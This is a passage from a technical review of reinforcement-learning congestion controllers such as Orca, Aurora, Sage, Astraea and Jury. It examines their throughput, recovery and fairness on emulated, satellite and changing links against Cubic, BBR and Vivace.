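A sender's action affects its next measurements, so one wrong action can lead to another. Yang and colleagues found an example on a second synthetic trace, this time without added noise. About 17 seconds into the run, the RTT was close to its minimum. Cubic correctly computed windows of more than 100 packets, but Orca's policy repeatedly reduced them to fewer than 50.

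Orca's window rule shows how strong the policy's intervention was:

2²ᵃ = W / W_Cubic < 50 / 100 = 1/2, so a < −0.5

Since a ranges from −1 to 1, the action was in the lowest quarter of its range. A small error would not have had this effect. An action of −0.1, for example, reduces Cubic's window by only 13%.

A simplified case shows how the state can persist. Suppose the window is 48 packets on the example link of 100 Mbps and 40 ms, where 333 packets fill the path. Throughput is about 14 Mbps, the queue is empty and no packets are lost. Cubic raises the window to 108 packets, and the policy responds with an action of −0.585, which cuts it back to 48. The next measurements are nearly the same, and the policy's action is too because its weights are fixed. The flow can stay at this rate until the link changes enough to produce a different action.

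Hand-written controllers have explicit ways to recover from a very low sending rate. Cubic's window keeps growing with time as long as no packet is lost, and BBR tries a higher rate in every probing cycle. In Orca, the learned policy can cancel Cubic's growth, so recovery depends on what the policy has learned to do at very low rates. Training may include few examples of those rates. Aurora's simulator, for instance, never started a sender below 30% of the link's capacity, although the sender could then slow itself below that level.

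An outdated minimum RTT makes recovery even harder. The route change starts the decline, and the policy's response prolongs it because the ratio remains misleading.

Yang and colleagues plot a trace in which Orca underuses an uncongested link for a prolonged period. They conclude only that Orca may fail to recover from such states. They also report the opposite error, in which Orca rapidly enlarges its window when it should not and causes persistent delay and loss. Both observations come from hand-constructed traces with frequent changes in capacity, so they show that the failures exist but not how common they are.

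In *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) report related behaviour in Sage. They ran Sage, BBR, Cubic and an older rule, NewReno, on separate emulated copies of the same link. Each change reached all the copies at the same moment, so differences in performance came from the controllers. Where Sage did much worse than the best hand-written controller, they compared the two controllers' actions step by step and found that Sage reduced its rate too sharply after capacity fell and raised it too slowly afterwards.

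This comparison is better evidence than a plot of one controller alone because it shows that a higher rate was possible and beneficial under the same conditions. Small corrections in the direction the comparison indicated also recovered much of the lost performance, which supports the finding that Sage had been too cautious or too aggressive at those moments. However, the comparison does not establish whether Sage was slow to recover because of its internal memory, its long-term averages or the recordings it learned from.

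### Differences between the simulator and the network

A link can match the capacity and delay used in a simulator and still produce measurements that never occurred there. Aurora performed poorly on an emulated path with 1 ms of latency, which Jay and colleagues attribute to packet-processing noise that its simulator lacked. Such noise can have a large effect on Aurora's latency gradient when the measurement interval is short. If noise raises the latency by 1 ms over a 2 ms interval, the gradient is 0.5, the same as when a sender exceeds the link's capacity by half. Over a 100 ms interval, the same noise produces a gradient of only 0.01.

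The explanation is plausible, but the 1 ms latency itself may also have contributed, since it is far below the 50 ms minimum in Aurora's training range. Training a second policy with 1 ms of noise in the simulator, or testing the original policy on a short path without noise, would separate the two causes, but Jay and colleagues report neither experiment. They do report good performance on many other emulated links, so the simulator's lack of packet processing was not a general obstacle.

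Late acknowledgements can cause similar errors. Yang and colleagues mention congestion on the return path and delayed acknowledgements, which a receiver holds back briefly so that one acknowledgement can confirm several packets. If an acknowledgement waits 10 ms on its way back, a 40 ms path has a measured RTT of 50 ms and minRTT/RTT falls to 0.8. A 10 ms queue in the forward direction would have the same effect, but the sender should slow down only for the forward queue. Aurora's simulator had only one sender, so no other flow's data could delay acknowledgements on the return link.

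BBR's designers anticipated part of this problem. According to Mazilu and colleagues, BBR deliberately sets its window well above the amount of data it normally has in the network, so that bunched acknowledgements do not interrupt sending. A learned controller can acquire a similar tolerance only if its training includes such bunches. Orca, Sage and Astraea have some advantage over Aurora because they trained on data from emulated links with real network software. None of the experiments above isolates acknowledgement timing as the cause of a failure in any of these four controllers.

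### Testing explanations of a policy's behaviour

A plausible explanation of a policy's behavior can be wrong. Mazilu and colleagues note that Orca's developers attributed its fairness partly to Cubic's pattern of gradual increases and sharp cuts. But when Mazilu's team tested Orca, they found that it shared capacity very unevenly in many settings, even with its Cubic component.

In experiments that varied capacity but not link delay, Chen and colleagues found that Orca and Canopy lost less utilisation under unfavourable conditions than hand-written controllers did. They tested another possible explanation for this, that a neural network, with its continuous range of actions, adjusts the window more smoothly than a fixed rule. They rejected it after measuring the average size of the window changes on a single difficult trace, which was 6,545 for Orca and 7,149 for Canopy, compared with 180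 for Cubic and at most 951 for any hand-written controller. A logarithmic measure, which reduces the influence of very large windows, gave the same ordering of learned and hand-written controllers.

They suggest instead that the learned controllers respond faster. In their plots, Orca's window rises and falls with the available capacity, while Cubic's follows it only loosely. They did not test this explanation by limiting how fast Orca responds, so it remains a conjecture. If it is correct, Orca succeeds on these links and fails on the traces from Yang and colleagues for the same reason, which is that its policy is free to make large adjustments. That freedom lets the policy follow a changing link, but it also lets the policy hold the window at less than half of what Cubic proposes.

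Another approach is to approximate the neural network with a readable model, such as a decision tree, which chooses an action through a series of simple comparisons. Hè and colleagues object that such approximations lose accuracy in the rare conditions where the worst failures occur. A tree fitted mostly to ordinary traffic may match the policy on that traffic but wrongly explain an unusual collapse.

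*CCA Reimagined* (2026) applies a related idea to a controller based on a large language model, a different kind of system from the policies discussed here. The researchers logged the controller's window, RTT, throughput, retransmissions and responses in simulations, then asked GPT-5 to turn the logs into written rules. According to these rules, the controller enlarges its window only when the RTT is stable, throughput is not falling and there are no retransmissions. An engineer can check such rules against new runs, but they summarise recorded behaviour, so they offer little guidance about conditions missing from the logs.

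## Tests with one sender on a changed link

The simplest test of a policy on an unfamiliar link uses one sender and keeps the link's properties fixed for the whole run. Aurora did well in most such tests. When researchers at the University of Sussex changed the link's properties during a run, Orca, Sage and Astraea all used much less of its capacity than Cubic did.

### Aurora outside its training range

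Jay and colleagues tested Aurora in Mininet on a standard link of 30 Mbps with 30 ms of latency, a queue of 1,000 packets and no random loss. They varied one property at a time, ran each test for two minutes and compared Aurora with Cubic and Vivace.

| Property | Training range | Test range | Aurora's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 1.2–6 Mbps | 1–128 Mbps | Almost full use of the link throughout |
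| Latency | 50–500 ms | 1–512 ms | Poor at 1 ms |
| Queue | 2–2,981 packets | 1–10,000 packets | Throughput similar to Vivace's and well above Cubic's |
| Random loss | 0–5% | Up to 8% | Near-full throughput at higher loss rates than Cubic or Vivace could bear |

The standard link already had five times the highest capacity used in training and three fifths of the lowest latency, so the queue and loss tests combined several values outside the training range.

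In the capacity tests, Aurora's latency stayed far below Cubic's and close to Vivace's. A sender that always transmitted too fast would also have kept the link full, but its packets would have waited in the 1,000-packet queue, which takes 0.4 seconds to drain at 30 Mbps. The low latency shows that Aurora was not doing this. Aurora's success on fast links fits the design of its inputs, which do not depend on the link's scale. Jay and colleagues blame packet-processing noise for the poor result at 1 ms.

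In one further test, the link's capacity changed every five seconds to a new value between 16 and 32 Mbps, a kind of variation that Aurora's training had never included. Aurora nearly matched BBR's throughput with much lower latency. Compared with Copa, a hand-written controller designed for low delay, it had 4.2% more throughput and 16% more latency. But the changes were mild, since the base latency stayed at 32 ms and capacity could at most double. Aurora can double its sending rate in 28 steps at full strength, or about 0.9 seconds if each step lasts 32 ms.

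Jay and colleagues call Aurora surprisingly robust outside its training conditions, and their results support this for fixed links. However, they say they chose the size of Aurora's neural network partly because it performed well in these tests, so the tests were not entirely independent of the design.

### The limits of a fixed link

A test with one sender on a fixed link shows whether a policy settles at a suitable rate when a property of the link is unfamiliar. Once it settles, the policy receives nearly the same measurements in every interval, so a two-minute run contains about 4,000 intervals of 30 ms but few different situations. Mazilu and colleagues criticise the published tests of Aurora and Orca on these grounds. On such a link, the minimum RTT cannot become outdated and no other sender fills the queue. A long average also hides a slow rise to full speed, since taking five seconds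 to reach it lowers average throughput over a two-minute run by at most about 4%.

Buffer size can also distort a comparison. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Congestion Control*, a set of slides on an earlier Sussex study, Giacomoni asks whether higher throughput means higher efficiency when the buffer may be shallow. This question applies to Jay and colleagues' 25-second trace, in which a trained policy filled a lossy 30 Mbps link that Cubic left partly idle. The link's queue held only ten packets, and a queue that small reduces Cubic's throughput even without random loss. The trace therefore does not show how much of Cubic's deficit came from the small queue and how much from random loss.

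A sender can also achieve high throughput while retransmitting many packets, which a throughput plot doesn't show. Giacomoni reports that with small buffers, Orca retransmitted up to a thousand times as many packets as Cubic. Each dropped packet has already used capacity on the links before the bottleneck.

### The design of the Sussex study

The October 2025 study by Mazilu and colleagues covers 6,270 flows and 404 hours of experiments. It compares Orca, Sage and Astraea, using their developers' published weights, against Vivace, Cubic and BBRv3. Mazilu and colleagues left out Aurora because their earlier study had found that it performed very poorly, particularly when several flows shared a link.

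All the experiments ran in Mininet. The researchers gave each sender and receiver large buffers so that the network, not the computers at its ends, would limit throughput. They also switched off the hardware features that merge packets and checked that the extra processor load did not affect the results.

Mazilu and colleagues ran Sage inside a virtual machine because its developers supply it only as a ready-made Linux 4.19 kernel, which did not run directly on the Sussex machine. The other controllers ran directly on the hardware with kernel 6.4. The researchers also ran those controllers in virtual machines and got consistent results, so virtualisation is unlikely to explain Sage's performance. They do not report a similar check on the difference between the kernels.

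The controllers also needed different tools to measure goodput. Orca, Sage and Astraea came with receivers that recorded it, while Vivace, Cubic and BBR relied on other software. Small differences between controllers may therefore come from the tools, but most of the differences in the experiments below were large.

### Changing capacity and base RTT

In the responsiveness experiment mentioned earlier, the link's capacity and base RTT change every ten seconds, with new values drawn uniformly at random from 1 to 100 Mbps and 20 to 200 ms. Each run lasted 300 seconds. Mazilu and colleagues repeated the experiment 50 times, testing every controller on the same sequence of links within each repetition.

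Cubic did best, with BBR slightly behind. BBR lost some time because it can wait up to three seconds before probing for new capacity. Vivace did much worse than either. Astraea achieved less than half of the optimum, or less than about 25 Mbps at an average capacity of about 50 Mbps. Orca also did badly, especially when the base RTT jumped, and in one plotted run its sending rate collapsed at such a jump. Sage had the lowest average of the six controllers and often failed to respond to changes in capacity or RTT.

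In a similar experiment in its developers' own paper, Vivace beat every controller they compared it with. Mazilu and colleagues attribute the different result here to longer delays. The original experiment used delays of 10 to 100 ms. Vivace measures the effect of each trial rate over about one round trip, so it searches more slowly when delays are longer. Even a controller that keeps learning on the live link can therefore do well or badly in a test depending on the range of delays the testers choose.

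The experiment is especially hard for controllers that rely on the lowest recorded RTT. Each run has 30 settings in random order, and on average only about four of them, including the first, have a lower RTT than all earlier ones. The recorded minimum is therefore outdated for the other 26 or so. Real routes do not usually change in this way, so the results give little indication of how often a sender on an ordinary connection would have the same problem.

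Astraea's small steps may have contributed to its poor result, but they are unlikely to explain the loss of more than half the capacity over a whole run. The most extreme change possible in the experiment, from 1 Mbps and 20 ms to 100 Mbps and 200 ms, requires a window a thousand times larger. With the 30 ms intervals used in training, Astraea needs at least 8.4 seconds to make that change, and the link changes again after 10 seconds. A smaller change, from 25 Mbps and 60 ms to 75 Mbps and 120 ms, takes only about 2.2 seconds.

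### Random loss

The ranking of learned and hand-written controllers changed in a companion experiment by Mazilu and colleagues. They again drew a new capacity between 1 and 100 Mbps every ten seconds, but they fixed the base RTT at 100 ms and drew a random loss rate between 0 and 5% with each new capacity. Orca, Sage and Astraea withstood the losses and did slightly better than in the experiment with changing RTTs. Cubic's sending rate stayed very low, and BBR's collapsed.

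Both failures follow from the controllers' written rules. According to Cardwell and colleagues, a loss rate of 1% holds Cubic to 3 Mbps at this RTT. The link offered about 50 Mbps on average, but its loss rate was above 1% about four fifths of the time and above BBR's 2% limit about three fifths of the time. Neither controller can determine that these losses were unrelated to its sending rate.

Orca's resistance is notable because Orca includes Cubic. The policy can cancel Cubic's cuts, which probably explains the result, although Mazilu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

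None of the three learned controllers has a confirmed training range for random loss, so it is uncertain whether this condition was new to them. Their policies may have generalized to unseen losses, or they may have trained on similar ones. In either case, they did better than Cubic and BBR under conditions that can occur on a poor radio link. Jay and colleagues consider a loss range of 0 to 5% wide enough to cover most Internet traffic, though an average loss of 2.5% is still severe.

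Vivace again did better than all three learned controllers, even though it performed worse at loss rates of up to 5% than at the 0 to 1% its developers tested. So controllers without frozen policies can also resist random loss.

The two experiments differ in both loss and RTT, so the learned controllers' small improvement is hard to interpret. If jumps in the base RTT had been their only problem, fixing the RTT should have helped them a lot, unless the added losses cancelled most of the benefit. Changes in capacity may also have caused a substantial part of the shortfall. A run with changing capacity, a fixed RTT and no random loss would have separated these possibilities.

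### Changes between familiar values

A second Sussex study comes closer to separating the effect of change from the effect of unfamiliar values. In *An Experimental Study of Congestion Control in LEO Satellite Networks*, Mazilu, Valentine and colleagues (2025) tested Astraea, Vivace, Cubic, BBR and two controllers designed for satellites in low Earth orbit. They did not test Orca or Sage.

In one experiment, the link's capacity and base RTT changed every 15 seconds, the interval at which Starlink terminals reconfigure their connections. Capacity varied between 50 and 100 Mbps, and base RTT between 10 and 100 ms. The buffer was one mean BDP, about 516 kB, which is 0.4 to 8 times the BDP of the individual settings. Astraea reached only about half of the optimum, even though the capacities, RTTs and relative buffer sizes were all within its training range.

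The values therefore cannot explain the failure. The brief interruptions at each change and the absence of competing flows were new to Astraea, but both were the same throughout the run that the researchers plot. In that run, Astraea used all the available capacity until 135 seconds, when the base RTT was at its lowest, and much less once the base RTT was higher. This is good evidence that the change in RTT caused the failure, as the outdated-minimum explanation predicts, though it comes from one plotted run.

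BBR also had trouble when the base RTT changed. After one sharp rise, it sent far below capacity for about 12 seconds, until its old RTT estimate expired.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with random loss of up to 1%, changing nothing else, which makes it a cleaner test of loss than the one in the October study. Astraea's goodput was still poor but barely changed. Vivace also handled the loss well, while Cubic's sending rate collapsed and BBR used less of the available capacity than before.

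BBR has difficulty even though it tolerates a loss rate of up to 2%, because it applies that limit to each round trip. On a path of 50 Mbps and 10 ms, a round trip carries only about 42 packets, so one lost packet is a loss rate of 2.4%. Random losses that average 1% or less can therefore exceed the limit quite often on short paths.

### Orca beyond its bandwidth range

In the October study, Mazilu and colleagues conclude that Orca struggles to use capacities even slightly above its training range. They give no figures for this claim and describe no experiment that runs a single Orca flow on progressively faster links. Their reported experiments stop at 100 Mbps, as did the earlier tests of Orca and Aurora that Giacomoni describes. Orca's training range is unverified, so it is also unclear which of the tested capacities were outside it.

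The claim is plausible, but no measurements support it. One of Orca's inputs is the number of acknowledgements in each interval, which rises with the link's speed and could reach values that never occurred in training. There is stronger evidence that Orca behaves consistently. Mazilu and colleagues repeated the earlier study's experiments on different hardware, including virtual machines, and got different results in only one case.

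Astraea reportedly does better. It can operate far outside the ranges of capacity and RTT it was trained on, although it does not stay fair that far out. Sage also works on a wide range of links, but its sending rate becomes unstable outside its training range. Together with Aurora's results, these findings suggest that link conditions that are fixed outside the training range often harm a single flow less than conditions that keep changing.

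### Satellite, cellular and live paths

Because random draws do not reproduce any particular network, the satellite study by Mazilu and colleagues also used emulated paths based on satellite orbits, between pairs of cities such as San Diego and New York. On these paths, the base RTT changes as satellites move and connections pass from one satellite to another. A single Astraea flow made very poor use of every path they tested, and the queues stayed almost empty. BBR followed the capacity fairly well, with short periods of underuse after sharp rises in the RTT. Vivace also left some capacity unused.

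Cubic lost throughput on the San Diego–New York path because frequent handovers caused packet losses faster than its window could recover. Elsewhere it used the link well but filled the buffers, which raised its RTT to as much as 2.14 times the base RTT.

LeoCC, a hand-written controller derived from BBR, used all the available capacity on every path. A companion program notifies it when the path changes, and it then discards its old estimates and measures the new path. It had the highest retransmission rate because it briefly sends too much each time it does this. Unlike Astraea, LeoCC receives a reliable signal that its old measurements no longer apply, and its results show that a sender with such a signal can follow these paths.

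Evidence from cellular and Wi-Fi links is older and less detailed. In *DeepCC*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2021) tested Indigo, a controller trained offline, and several others in repeated 50-second runs. Indigo kept delay low on a link that suited its training assumptions but did worse on one that did not. They used this result to motivate their own controller, and their comparison does not show which property of the link caused the decline.

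In live tests on Starlink, reported in *Unveiling TCP BBR Dominance in Starlink Internet*, De Silva, Pokhrel and Kua (2026) found that the RTT stayed fairly stable for about 15 seconds at a time and then jumped to a new level. This confirms that the conditions in the satellite experiments are realistic in this respect. In April 2026 they sent traffic between one Starlink terminal in Melbourne and servers in six cities, with ten 300-second runs for each combination of controller, city and direction.

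When only one flow used the connection, BBR reached median download rates of 134 to 248 Mbps, well above Cubic on most paths. PCC, a controller related to Vivace that also learns on the live link, was faster than BBR on some paths but retransmitted more packets. The true capacity at each moment was unknown, so these results rank the controllers but don't show how much capacity each one wasted.

In De Silva and colleagues' Starlink measurements, BBR's median download rate was above 160 Mbps, the highest capacity in Astraea's training, for four of the six cities. For two of those four, it was also above 192 Mbps, the highest in Sage's training. The study did not test Orca, Sage or Astraea, but a frozen policy on these paths would have to handle capacities outside its training as well as a base RTT that changes several times a minute.

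## Tests with several senders on one link

A policy trained on single flows can fail when another sender shares the link, even if the link's capacity, RTT and buffer match those seen in training. This is because each sender's actions change what the other measures. When a sender has a link to itself, the queue depends only on its own rate. If it sends 110 Mbps into a 100 Mbps link and then slows to 90, the queue shrinks. But if two flows send 60 and 50 Mbps, and the first slows to 40 while the second speeds up to 70, the queue keeps growing as before and the first sender has only lost throughput.

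A flow's throughput alone doesn't show its share of the link. A flow that gets 25 Mbps may have all of a 25 Mbps link, or a quarter of a 100 Mbps link, which may be less than its fair share.

All the fairness results below come from emulated or simulated links.

### Aurora

Aurora's reward helps explain why a sender trained alone takes capacity from others. In a hypothetical example, two flows share a 6 Mbps link, which carries 500 packets per second, and each gets 250. One raises its rate until it gets 300 and the other gets 200. The extra 50 packets per second add 10 × 50 = 500 points to its reward. If the overload causes 10% loss and adds 100 ms of delay, the penalties are 2,000 × 0.1 = 200 points for loss and 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 points for delay, which leaves a gain of 200. The other flow loses 500 points of throughput and incurs the same penalties, so its reward falls by 800. The combined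 reward falls by 600, but each flow's reward counts only its own throughput, loss and delay.

Aurora trained without competitors, so once the link was full, it could not gain capacity by sending faster, and the penalties in its reward were enough to hold it back. A competitor that slows down after every loss gives up capacity that Aurora can take, so the penalties no longer hold Aurora back.

Liao and colleagues started three Aurora flows one after another on an 80 Mbps link with an RTT of 60 ms and a buffer of 8 × BDP. The established flow left no capacity for the others. When they ran one Aurora flow against one to ten Cubic flows on a 100 Mbps link, Aurora got roughly 10 to 60 times the average throughput of a Cubic flow. Competition is a more likely cause of these results than link speed. Both links were far faster than those in Aurora's training, but Aurora had handled fast links well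 when it was alone.

Jay and colleagues had left open whether training could make Aurora share a link. *Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) took up the question but aimed only to train Aurora not to keep increasing its rate. *Fair-Aurora* (Mbrice and Liu, 2026), a student report for a university course, compares three other changes in a simplified simulator. The first penalises a flow for exceeding its estimated fair share. The second adds two inputs, the estimated number of competitors and the flow's estimated fraction of the capacity. The third raises the penalty for loss from 2,000 to 8,000.

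The students measured fairness with Jain's index,

J = (Σxᵢ)² / (n · Σxᵢ²)

where xᵢ is the throughput of flow i and n is the number of flows. The index is 1 for equal shares and 1/n if one flow takes everything. They ran each modified version first against an unmodified Aurora flow and then against a Cubic flow.

| Version of Aurora | Jain's index with an unmodified Aurora flow | Throughput relative to Cubic |
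|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.901 | 9.5 times |
| Penalty for exceeding the fair share | 0.876 | 13.0 times |
| Two extra inputs | 0.863 | 11.4 times |
| Higher loss penalty | 0.873 | 5.2 times |

All three changes lowered the index below the unmodified pair's 0.901, a value at which one flow gets about twice as much of the link as the other. A stronger fair-share penalty reduced it to 0.638. Only one flow in each pair was modified, so these runs do not show how two modified flows would share a link. Only the higher loss penalty improved how Aurora shared a link with Cubic.

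The unmodified flows shared capacity much more evenly in this test than in the one by Liao and colleagues. This may be because the flows together carried only about 3.5 Mbps, which is inside Aurora's training range. Mbrice and Liu suggest instead that random loss of up to 5% in their training made Aurora cautious, but this seems less likely because Aurora's original training included the same range of loss. They trained each version only once, so the small differences between versions may also be due to chance.

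In their tests against Cubic, unmodified Aurora reduced Cubic's throughput by an average of 24% compared with what Cubic achieved alone on the same link. Much of the 9.5-fold gap therefore seems to be capacity that Cubic would have left unused even without Aurora on the link.

### The Sussex experiments with competing flows

The October 2025 study by Mazilu and colleagues provides the broadest comparison. In its basic experiment, two flows using the same controller share a 100 Mbps link, with base RTTs from 20 to 200 ms and buffers of 0.2, 1 and 4 × BDP. The first flow runs for 2,000 base RTTs (80 seconds at a base RTT of 40 ms), and the second joins after a quarter of that time. The researchers compare the two goodputs over the last 500 RTTs, so that slow controllers have time to settle. A ratio of 1 means equal shares, and 0.5 means that one flow got twice as much as the other.

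They then varied the experiment by giving the flows different RTTs, replacing one flow with a Cubic flow, and running four flows that started 25 seconds apart. They also used the layout described earlier, in which one flow crosses three 100 Mbps bottlenecks and each bottleneck carries one other flow.

Fairness has two common definitions in that layout. Max-min fairness makes the smallest share as large as possible, which gives every flow 50 Mbps. Proportional fairness maximises the sum of the logarithms of the throughputs. If the long flow gets x Mbps, the sum is

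log x + 3 · log(100 − x)

and it is largest when 1/x = 3/(100 − x), or x = 25. The long flow then gets 25 Mbps and each of the others gets 75 Mbps, which reflects the fact that the long flow uses capacity on three links.

### Orca

With equal RTTs and a buffer of 1 × BDP, one Orca flow consistently got more than twice as much bandwidth as the other. Orca was fairer with the smallest buffer, though still less fair than Cubic, and with the largest buffer it was fairer than Cubic at some RTTs. When the two flows had different RTTs, Orca became less fair as the difference grew with buffers of 1 and 4 × BDP. In the four-flow test at 200 ms, some Orca flows got almost no bandwidth.

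Against Cubic, Orca's share depended on the buffer and on which flow started first. These are the results with a base RTT of 100 ms:

| Buffer | Cubic starts first | Orca starts first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 × BDP | Orca dominates | Orca dominates |
| 1 × BDP | Shares settle near equality | Orca dominates |
| 4 × BDP | Orca gets almost nothing | Shares swing towards and away from equality |

With the smallest buffer, Orca dominated Cubic at every RTT. Cubic loses packets often in such a small buffer and cuts its window each time, while Orca's policy can override such cuts. When several Cubic flows joined an Orca flow at a base RTT of 30 ms, Orca got close to 100 times their average goodput.

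In the three-bottleneck layout, Orca's long flow got less than its proportional share with buffers of 0.2 or 1 × BDP. With a buffer of 4 × BDP, it came close to an equal share at short RTTs and to a proportional share at longer ones.

Because Orca's training range is unverified and its reward ignores other flows' throughput, it may share unevenly on familiar links too.

### Sage

Two Sage flows with equal RTTs usually shared the link fairly with buffers of 1 and 4 × BDP. With a buffer of 0.2 × BDP, which is below the minimum in Sage's training, they shared it less fairly at several RTTs, and results varied widely between runs. Sage could also be slow to settle. In one experiment with a base RTT of 80 ms and a buffer of 1 × BDP, the flows reached equal shares only after 110 seconds.

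None of Sage's recordings contains two flows with different RTTs. When one flow had an RTT of 20 ms, Sage was fairer than Cubic if the other flow's RTT was below about 100 ms, and less fair if it was longer. In the three-bottleneck layout, results were again erratic with the smallest buffer. With larger buffers and base RTTs of 20 to 60 ms, the long flow took more bandwidth than the flows that crossed only one link.

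A base RTT of 200 ms is also outside Sage's training range, but Sage shared capacity more evenly than Orca did in the four-flow test. Its goodput followed a pattern similar to Cubic's, which Mazilu and colleagues consider unsurprising because Sage was trained on recordings of several controllers, including Cubic. Behaviour learned from a hand-written rule may therefore carry over to some unfamiliar links.

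Sage's results against a single Cubic flow are more surprising, because its training included this situation and rewarded it for taking exactly a fair share. Its developers showed it sharing fairly with Cubic in one setting, and Mazilu and colleagues reproduced that result. Across their wider set of links, however, Sage yielded most of the capacity to Cubic when the buffer was 1 or 4 × BDP, and in the runs they plotted at 100 ms it eventually gave up nearly all of it. Both buffer sizes are within Sage's training range, so unfamiliarity with them cannot explain the failure. Mazilu and colleagues point out that Sage also learned from controllers that slow down when delay rises, and such controllers tend to lose capacity to Cubic, which fills the buffer.

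Sage became more aggressive as the number of Cubic flows grew. With the smallest buffer, its goodput ranged from about 1 to 100 times the Cubic average. Mazilu and colleagues suggest that Sage learned to respond to stronger pressure with a higher rate, but they did not test this explanation.

### Astraea

Pairs of Astraea flows shared the link almost equally with every buffer size, as long as the base RTT was within Astraea's training range of 10 to 140 ms. At 80 ms, their windows differed by about 50 packets, and a fair window was 333 packets. Fairness declined when both flows had RTTs of 160 to 200 ms. It also declined on links slower than 40 Mbps, the lowest capacity in training.

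An RTT not seen in training did little harm to fairness when the other flow's RTT was within the training range. With one flow at 20 ms and the other at up to 200 ms, Astraea was the fairest of the six controllers. Mazilu and colleagues attribute this to its reward, which treats flows alike regardless of RTT, and its fixed decision interval, which gives every flow the same number of adjustments per second.

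In the four-flow test at 200 ms, all the flows were outside the training range. They settled quickly but shared the capacity very unevenly, and the flow that started first kept most of it. Astraea still used the link well and kept the queue short.

Liao and colleagues had reported much better results on unfamiliar links. In their tests, Jain's index stayed above 0.95 for two to eight flows at capacities of 20 to 200 Mbps and RTTs of up to 200 ms. An index of 0.95 still allows a noticeably uneven split, since two flows with 61% and 39% of the link would reach it, but it rules out one flow holding a large majority of the link. Mazilu and colleagues suspect that a queue setting in the published tests, which itself divides capacity evenly, improved the results.

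In the three-bottleneck layout, Astraea was the only learned policy that stayed close to proportional fairness with all three buffers, as long as its training had covered the base RTT. This is notable because Astraea was not trained on this layout.

Astraea's training did not include Cubic. Against one Cubic flow, Astraea got less of the link as the buffer grew, because Cubic filled the buffer and Astraea responded to the delay by shrinking its window. Cubic took essentially the whole link at RTTs above 140 ms with a buffer of 1 × BDP, and above 60 ms with 4 × BDP. The two shared the link more evenly with the smallest buffer, which can add very little delay. But when Astraea competed with several Cubic flows at that buffer size and a base RTT of 30 ms, it got at least ten times their average goodput.

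### Unfairness in hand-written controllers

Hand-written controllers can be just as unfair in some of these tests. Two Cubic flows with different RTTs shared the link unevenly, especially with the smallest buffer. With equal RTTs and a buffer of 4 × BDP, Cubic moved towards equal shares very slowly, because it relies on losses to even out the windows, and these are rare when the buffer is large.

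BBRv3 dominated a single Cubic flow with buffers of 0.2 and 1 × BDP. Against several Cubic flows, it got two to three times their average goodput with the same buffers, and an even higher multiple with a 4 × BDP buffer. Two BBRv3 flows also shared the link unevenly in some cases. When their RTTs differed and the buffer was 1 × BDP, the flow with the longer RTT starved the other.

With equal RTTs and a buffer of 4 × BDP, the second BBRv3 flow sometimes got far too little bandwidth. Mazilu and colleagues traced this to that flow's start-up phase. If the second flow began just after the first had renewed its RTT estimate, it found little free capacity, ended its start-up early and kept too low an estimate of capacity. Whether this happened depended on small differences in starting time.

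Vivace, which learns on the live link, divided bandwidth fairly between its flows when their RTTs were equal. When the RTTs differed, the flow with the shorter RTT dominated, probably because Vivace adjusts each flow's rate once per RTT. A flow with a 20 ms RTT makes ten adjustments for every one made by a flow with a 200 ms RTT. Against Cubic, Vivace gave up much of the bandwidth because slowing down reduced delay, which improved its score.

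These results show that perfect fairness is an unrealistic standard for learned controllers. Still, in the three-bottleneck layout, Cubic and BBRv3 both came close to proportional fairness, while Orca and Sage often did not.

### Jury

In *Achieving Fairness Generalizability for Learning-based Congestion Control with Jury*, Tian, Liao and colleagues (2025) propose a controller designed to remain fair on unfamiliar links. They begin with a weakness in Astraea, which Tian and Liao had also worked on. When trained on links of up to 100 Mbps, Astraea shared capacity well at 100 Mbps but not at 350 Mbps.

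The researchers attribute the problem to Astraea's throughput inputs. A policy needs information about a flow's throughput so that large flows can slow down while small ones speed up. But on a faster link, those inputs take values that never occurred in training. When they removed the throughput inputs and retrained Astraea, the flows could hardly settle even on the training links.

Jury therefore leaves fairness to a written formula. Its policy receives only the change in RTT from one interval to the next and the corresponding change in the share of packets that arrive. Flows at the same bottleneck should measure much the same changes, whatever their throughput, so the policy should return the same output for all of them. That output is a range of actions with centre μ and radius δ. The formula then picks an action within the range according to s, the flow's estimated share of the link:

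a = μ + (1 − 2s) · δ

The action is μ + δ, the top of the range, for a flow with almost no capacity, and μ − δ, the bottom, for a flow with the whole link. Aurora's rule then converts the action into a change in the congestion window of at most 2.5% per interval.

To estimate s, Jury uses the effect of its own rate changes. On a full link of capacity c, a flow that sends at rate x while the others together send at rate y gets a throughput of

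c · x / (x + y)

If the flow multiplies its rate by m and the others do not change theirs, its throughput becomes

c · mx / (mx + y)

Dividing the second expression by the first gives the growth in throughput, g. Since s = x / (x + y), the result is

g = m / (1 + (m − 1) · s)

and solving for s gives

s = (m − g) / (g · (m − 1))

The sender can measure g and has chosen m, so it needs no information about the link's capacity or the number of competitors. The table below shows what happens on a 100 Mbps link when a flow raises its rate by 10%, and which action the formula gives if μ is 0 and δ is 0.5.

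| Throughput before | Throughput after | Growth | Estimated share | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Mbps | 21.6 Mbps | 7.8% | 0.2 | +0.3 |
| 50 Mbps | 52.4 Mbps | 4.8% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 80 Mbps | 81.5 Mbps | 1.9% | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| 100 Mbps | 100 Mbps | 0% | 1 | −0.5 |

If every flow receives the same μ and the same positive δ, a larger flow always gets a lower action. The flows can all hold steady only when every action is 0, which requires equal shares. This holds regardless of the link's capacity or what the policy learned about fairness, but it applies only to how the flows divide the link. Five flows with equal shares each get an action of μ + 0.6δ, so the policy must lower μ to −0.6δ to keep the total rate steady. Its ability to do that on an unfamiliar link still depends on training.

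The estimate is sensitive to noise because the steps are small. With a step of 2.5%, an error of one percentage point in g changes the estimated share by about 0.4. Jury therefore averages its measurements and limits extreme values. When an action is close to 0, Jury often replaces it with 1 or −1 at random, because a larger step produces a clearer response. Tian and colleagues report that the remaining noise does little harm, since the errors average out over many small adjustments.

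The derivation also assumes that the other flows keep their rates constant. If all flows raised their rates by 10% at once, none would gain throughput, and Jury would estimate that each had the whole link. Jury's random steps should make such simultaneous changes less frequent, but Tian and colleagues do not measure how often they occur.

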